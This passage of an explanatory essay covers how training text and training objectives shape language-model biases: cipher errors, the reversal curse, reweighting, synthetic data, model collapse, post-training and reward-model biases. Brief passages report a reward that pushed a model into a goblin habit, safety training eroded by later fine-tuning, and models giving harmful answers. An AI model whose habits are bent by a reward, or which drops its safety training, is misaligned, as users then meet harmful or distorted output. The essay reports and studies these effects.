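| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding rot-13 | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
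| Swapping each "a" or "the" with the word before it | Probability of the answer | 83% | 2% |
| Encoding in rot-13 | Probability of the original sentence | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Frequency of the variant | 42% | 23% |

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer given the question is in proportion to

P(question | answer) × P(answer).

For a cipher, the first factor should be zero for every answer but the right one, so the second should make no difference. But a model that can't decode the cipher with certainty gives several answers some probability, and the more ordinary sentence then has an advantage. In one test, the right answer was "their names were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 wrote "changed". If, for example, its decoding favoured "chanted" by 10 to 1, but "changed" was 100 times as likely in such a sentence, the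 model would favour "changed" by 10 to 1. Decoding that favoured "chanted" by 1,000 to 1 would reverse those odds.

This also explains why models do so badly on rare ciphers. A model trained on few examples of a shift of 10 gets almost no information from the coded message, so it produces text that would be likely without it. GPT-4 replied with "To be or not to be" when given a sentence about a university professor in that cipher.

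These models dated from 2023 and early 2024, and the researchers asked them for the answer straight away. Working step by step improved GPT-4's results substantially, but the same pattern remained. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on rare tasks, but it still made more mistakes and needed more reasoning when the answer was improbable.

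No one seems to have published a repeat of these tests on the reasoning models of 2026. These models should solve the ciphers easily, since they can shift one letter at a time or write a short program to do it. McCoy and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 did much better when it could run code. If frequency still has an effect, it is more likely to appear in harder tasks, or in how long a model has to reason to reach the answer.

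### The reversal curse

A model may also learn a fact in one direction only. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues tested GPT-4 on celebrities and their parents. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it identified Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

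The celebrity results might have arisen only because the training data contained little about the celebrities' parents. The researchers therefore also fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that a man called Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. A model trained on a sentence that began with the composer's name could not answer who wrote the piece, and it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

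Next-word prediction helps explain why a model trained on "A is B" can have difficulty recalling from training that B is A. Training on the sentence makes B more likely after A, but that step does not make A more likely after B. A person who learns the sentence can usually use it in both directions, and so can a model that has the sentence in its prompt, because it can look back at the words.

A model can use reasoning to work around the problem. It can think of actors who might fit, recall each one's mother and check whether the name matches. It can also search the web. Neither method adds the missing link to the model's memory, and the first works only if the model thinks of the right actor.

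### When text and objective cause a fault together

The reversal curse looks like a fault of the training objective, but the text also contributes. People write about Tom Cruise and mention his mother, while few pages start with her. If half of them did, ordinary next-word prediction would teach the model to link the names in both directions, and the problem would go unnoticed.

Researchers have removed much of this fault by changing either the training text or the training objective. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order but the names intact. The models became much better at answering reversed questions. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage. It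 did better than GPT-4o at supplying the line before a given line of a poem.

Reverse training is hard to classify because it can be described as a change to either the text or the training objective. It reverses the order of the words in the text, but predicting the next word of a reversed sentence is the same as predicting the previous word of the original.

The ciphers raise a similar problem. A developer could add thousands of examples with a shift of 12, or use reinforcement learning to reward correct decoding until the model learns a method that works for any shift. Both should help, but success from changing either the data or the training method wouldn't rule out the other as a contributor to the fault. The training text reflects real usage here, since people do use rot-13 far more than rot-12. McCoy and colleagues also caution that the problem may not be specific to next-word prediction,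 because any system that learns statistically from examples would probably do better on tasks it had seen more often.

In these cases, the text and the training objective cause the behaviour together. The text mostly states each fact in one direction, and a model trained with this objective learns the fact only in that direction. There is no good way to say what share of the reversal curse each causes, because most of it would disappear if either the text stated facts in both directions or the objective taught the model both directions.

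OpenAI's earlier models were also trained on text about goblins but seldom mentioned them. The reward is what changed, so it makes sense to attribute the goblin mentions to the reward. The text was still necessary, since a model that had never encountered the word would hardly have written it. We can't make the same comparison with an earlier stage for the reversal curse, because nearly all language models have learned from the same kind of text with the same objective.

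## Which remedy suits which cause?

Researchers removed much of the reversal curse by changing either the text or the objective, but developers seldom have that choice. Rewriting the corpus would not have stopped a reward from favouring goblins, and a better reward would not bring back the pages that a word list removed from C4. These are the main causes, each with the remedy that acts on it most directly:

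| Cause | Remedy | Best evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsaid facts | Ask people for them, or use images and other records | New instructions raised captions with negation from 2 to 52 in 100 | People add only what the instructions name |
| Filtered-out text | Loosen the filter | Models that differed only in their filters differed in toxicity and question answering | Spam and toxic pages come back too |
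| Over-represented stories | Add different stories, or label the source | Documents about well-behaved AI cut a base model's harmful answers from 45% to 9% | Later training can override the documents |
| Faulty rewards | Remove or rebalance the reward | OpenAI's records show one reward favouring goblins | Fine-tuning examples may already contain the habit |
| Limits of the objective | Change the objective, or train on text in both directions | Reverse training made models much better at reversed questions | The model needs new training |

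### Reweighting

Developers who know roughly how the selection function s(x) favours one thing over another can correct for this by weighting each example by 1/s(x). In the invented banana example, writers gave the colour of 1% of yellow bananas and 30% of green ones, so each yellow mention gets a weight of 100 and each green one a weight of about 3.3. The 95 yellow mentions then count as 9,500 and the 150 green ones as 500, which restores the true share of green bananas, 5%.

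The weights have to be about right. A developer who thought the ratio between the two rates was 10 to 1 instead of 30 to 1 would estimate that 14% of bananas are green, which is much better than 61% but still nearly three times too high. Weighting also makes the estimate noisier, because most of it now depends on 95 sentences. By a standard measure, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each mention, the 245 weighted mentions give an estimate about as precise as 105 unweighted ones would.

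Giving text a higher weight in pretraining usually means repeating it. *XDoGE* (2025) does this with languages, training the model several times on a language's text if that language's weight exceeds its share of the corpus. But repeating a sentence about a yellow banana also makes the other words in the sentence more frequent.

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, encountered this problem with fine-tuning data. In one dataset, each example is a pair of sentences labeled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The word "nobody" appears in 2,368 pairs labeled "contradiction" and in 13 with another label, so a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the word appears. The researchers reweighted the examples to even out the labels for 3,866 words at once. The average imbalance fell from 0.057 to 0.040 in this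 dataset and from 0.154 to 0.047 in a second dataset of paired questions from Quora. Models fine-tuned on the reweighted examples were somewhat less biased, but they still did clearly better when a word came with its usual label.

Pretraining could not explain all of the remaining bias, because models trained from scratch on the same examples had it too. One likely reason is that balancing single words made pairs of words less balanced. In the first dataset, the average imbalance of word pairs rose from 0.059 to 0.122. Another likely reason is that the examples lacked variety. To balance "nobody" completely, the 13 unusual pairs would have to count for twice as much as the other 2,368 together, and there would still be only 13 of them. Pretraining may respond differently because these were short texts with fixed labels, but both problems could arise there too.

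### Collecting what people leave out

Reweighting the data cannot restore a fact that nobody mentioned, so someone has to ask for it. Asking worked for the hotel guests with middling opinions and for the caption writers. But instructions can also create a gap. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* points out that COCO's instructions told people not to describe what might have happened before or after the picture, and COCO's captions contain even less about time than captions from the web.

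The study paid its caption writers $15 an hour. If each caption takes a minute, a million captions would cost about $250,000, and recaptioning all of LAION's two billion images would cost about $500 million. Collecting new data therefore suits gaps that a developer can identify and fill with a fairly small dataset. Even then, the gain may be modest, as it was when chemists added failed reactions to a model's training data.

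Records other than text contain some of what writers omit. Images helped CLIP with typical colours, but they help much less with negation and time. Published photographs also have their own selection bias, since people take more pictures at weddings than on the way to work.

Sensors avoid more of this selection. A camera above a road films all the cars that pass safely as well as the one that crashes, and a robot that handles cups can record how often a dropped one breaks. Somebody still decides where to put the camera, and the recordings need a link to language before a chatbot can use them. The case for using sensors and robots to correct reporting bias rests more on this reasoning than on experiments.

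### Labelling text by source

Over-represented text may do less harm if each training document is labeled with its source. A model trained on unlabeled thrillers and technical manuals has to infer from the words alone which kind of document it is continuing. With labels, it can learn separate proportions for each kind.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a simple way to show a model the source of each document. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with its web address. The last 10% uses plain documents so that the model also works without an address. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens did as well on nine tests as an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels for a page's quality or topic brought no such gain.

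Training with labels can also make a model worse at recognising what kind of document it is reading when the label is missing. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, using artificial languages, that models trained with labels were worse than ordinary models at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt, but did better when the prompt was long enough. Many people give chatbots short prompts. Labels also cannot supply facts that every source omits. All three studies measured learning and test performance, not bias, so it is still unknown whether marking novels as novels would weaken the influence of stories about AI.

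### Having a model write the missing text

Synthetic documents are cheaper than human ones, and developers can write them about almost anything. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters to compare two kinds of synthetic document: web pages reworded by a model, and new textbook chapters that a model wrote on subjects drawn from web pages.

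With plenty of training data, models trained on a mix of one-third reworded pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on reworded pages alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbooks alone did notably worse. The ordinary web text was unfiltered, so part of the gain from rewording probably came from cleaning up the text.

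Faithfully rewording a page doesn't fill a gap in the corpus. If a page about bananas leaves out their colour, the reworded version will too. A newly written chapter can add the colour, but its content comes from the writing model, which learned from text with the same gap. GPT-4's captions, for example, left out much of what people's captions leave out. It is probably safer to give the writing model facts from outside the corpus, such as mortality statistics or people's ratings of typical colours, and have it write documents that include them.

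### Can models live on their own output?

Synthetic text also enters corpora by accident, because people post it online. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) use the term "model collapse" for what happens when each new model trains on the output of the one before. Rare cases disappear first, and after enough rounds the output may look little like the original text.

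Chance alone can leave an event out of a model's output. If a share q of passages mention the event and a model writes M passages, the probability that none of them mentions it is (1 − q)^M. For an event mentioned in one in 1,000 passages, a set of 1,000 passages has a 37% chance of omitting it. A model trained only on such a set cannot learn about the event, and neither can a model trained only on that model's output.

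Repeated training on model output could remove some facts that rarely appear in text. Reporting bias makes this loss more serious, because those facts may concern ordinary things that writers seldom mention, such as breathing.

The researchers fine-tuned a small Meta model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and so on. Later models predicted real articles less well. They produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some text the first model would never have produced. When each round also included a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

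Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text on the web adds to old text rather than replacing it. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. The loss rose from round to round when each model's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers kept all the stories. They also proved a version of this for a simple linear model, in which the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the data are replaced. If the data accumulate, round i adds at most 1/i² times the first round's error. Since the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, the total error is at most 1.65 times that of the first round.

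This is good evidence against a runaway decline, but weaker evidence that rare cases survive. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories at a kindergarten level, so the stories contained few rare cases to lose. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, models stopped generating details such as glasses even when all the data was kept.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite: collapse can occur even if only 1% of the data is synthetic. In their simplest model, as the amount of data grows, the synthetic part adds an error that approaches

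p² × D,

where p is the synthetic share and D measures how far the synthetic data depart from the real pattern. More data cannot reduce this error unless the synthetic share shrinks. But at 1% it is only a ten-thousandth of D, compared with a quarter at 50%, so "collapse" here means that improvement stops, not that the model writes gibberish. The researchers count any data that depart from the real pattern as synthetic. By that definition, the result also covers human writing with a reporting bias, for the same reason that a larger Facebook survey did not correct the vaccination figures.

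Much of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. When an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, one group called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said it was not, because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, think the catastrophic versions are avoidable but the loss of rare cases is a real threat. The theory is also unsettled. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of human data shrinks towards zero, but only under certain assumptions. Without them, collapse can be arbitrarily fast.

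Keeping human text in the training data is therefore sensible and probably enough to prevent a general breakdown, but it does not guarantee that a model will retain rare content. Developers have to test rare cases separately, because an average score can hold steady while performance on those cases gets worse.

### Does post-training repair a bias or cover it?

Post-training costs much less than a new corpus, so developers have good reason to try it first. If it has repaired a bias rather than hidden it, the improvement should last when the prompt is reworded or the model is trained further.

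Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models tend to revert to their pretrained behavior. They treat training as compression, in which a model of limited size has to fit both a huge pretraining corpus and a small set of post-training examples. In this theory, further training on new data worsens the fit to the smaller set far more than the fit to the larger one. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama models in three steps and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and vice versa. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave a lower loss in every comparison, though the gap ranged from large (0.167 against 0.235) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721).

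In a second test, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety declined faster. The decline then slowed, as it should if the models were approaching their pretraining behaviour. The initial decline was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

Neither test is conclusive. In the first, the loss depends partly on how predictable each copy's answers are, regardless of what the model learned before. In the second, the new examples taught the opposite of the old ones, so a model could become unsafe by learning from them rather than by reverting to earlier behavior. However, Ji and colleagues cite other work in which harmless fine-tuning data also weakened safety training, which is harder to explain as learning from the new examples.

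Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed biases through the stages of OLMo 3 7B. They asked for arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly, 30 times each, and then put the same question in 30 everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. After supervised fine-tuning, the model always chose the monarch when asked directly, and in 93% of the other settings. They call such a preference deep. Its preference for 42 as a random number was shallow, because it fell from 73% to 13%. These are the shares of the 4,442 questions with each kind of bias:

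| Stage | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| End of post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Post-training added many shallow biases and left the number of deep ones almost unchanged. The deeper a bias was after fine-tuning, the more likely the base model was to have favoured the same answer. Extra fine-tuning for variety lowered deep bias by 4.5 percentage points and shallow bias by 10.3. But deep biases were less common to begin with, so the difference in how hard the two are to remove may be smaller than those figures suggest.

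*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that, in the same model, post-training hardly changed which layers contain the units associated with social bias. This supports the same conclusion, but a model's behaviour can change even if the bias stays in the same layers.

There is also evidence that post-training does more than mask what a model learned in pretraining. Training Claude on ethical advice improved its behaviour in tests that looked nothing like the advice, and the improvement from training on documents about its constitution lasted through reinforcement learning. The good examples in *Alignment Pretraining* also had a lasting effect. After post-training, when the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples throughout training gave harmful answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

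Post-training can correct a bias, but a few thousand examples of the right answer to one kind of question are unlikely to be enough. The examples need to vary, and including the reasons for an answer seems to help.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

A fault in a reward can begin in pretraining. Developers often score answers with a separate reward model, which they usually build from an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. Among one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, a reward model built from Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest. One built from Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences.

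The researchers found the same split in the base models, before any preference training. They then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted. A developer who blamed the raters and paid for new ratings would probably keep much of the bias. Starting from another base model would be a better remedy, even though the comparison can't show whether the text or something else in pretraining made Llama and Gemma differ.

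The opposite mistake, blaming the text for a bias that came from the reward, can be more expensive. If OpenAI had blamed web text for its model's mentions of goblins, it might have removed the word from the corpus and pretrained a new model, and the reward would probably then have favoured trolls and raccoons. Sometimes changing the prompt is enough, without changing the text or the training. For instance, a few worked examples in the prompt helped PaLM use what it had already learned about colours.

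### An order of checks

A developer who notices a new odd behaviour should first list what changed since the last model, which costs nothing if the company keeps good records. After that it makes sense to go from cheap checks to expensive ones. The times below are rough estimates:

| Check | What it helps to find out | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question, change the setting and add examples | Whether the behaviour depends on the prompt | Minutes to hours |
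| Run the same test on saved copies from each training stage | When the behaviour appeared | Hours |
| Search the training data, and compare reward scores for answers with and without the behaviour | Which examples or rewards could have taught it | Hours to days, with a searchable index |
| Repeat the fine-tuning with new seeds and altered examples | Whether chance or the examples caused it | Days, for about a dozen small runs |
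| Pretrain small models on corpora that differ only in the suspected text | Whether the text caused it | About $35,000 for each model of 6.9 billion parameters |

The first check alone can save a lot of work. Across the four models Vo and colleagues compared, about three-quarters of the strong preferences disappeared when the question appeared in another setting. The second check needs a test that a base model can do.

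Searching the data often finds nothing definite. Vo and colleagues could trace only a small fraction of OLMo's biases to a particular fine-tuning example. The fourth check needs several seeds for each version of the data, as in the experiment by Itzhak and colleagues. Few developers will need the last check for a harmless verbal tic, but it is worth the money when the alternative is rebuilding a large model's corpus on a guess.

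### Publishing what a corpus contains

For most commercial models, only the developer can run more than the first of these checks. Vo and colleagues could trace OLMo 3's preferences through its training stages because the Allen Institute for AI has released the model's data and a version from each stage. They found strong preferences on even more questions in Claude Sonnet 5 (77.7%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (54.5%), but could not trace them without similar releases. For the same reason, the caption researchers could not explain why closed models count better than open ones.

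Developers have reasons not to publish a whole corpus: it may contain copyrighted books and personal details, and competitors could copy the selection. But a developer could provide much of the benefit without the full text by publishing the share of each source, language and year, along with the filter rules and a sample of what each filter removed. It could also let outside researchers search the corpus for a phrase and get back a count. Researchers could then check whether a model's habit matches its own training text, instead of comparing it with some other public corpus.
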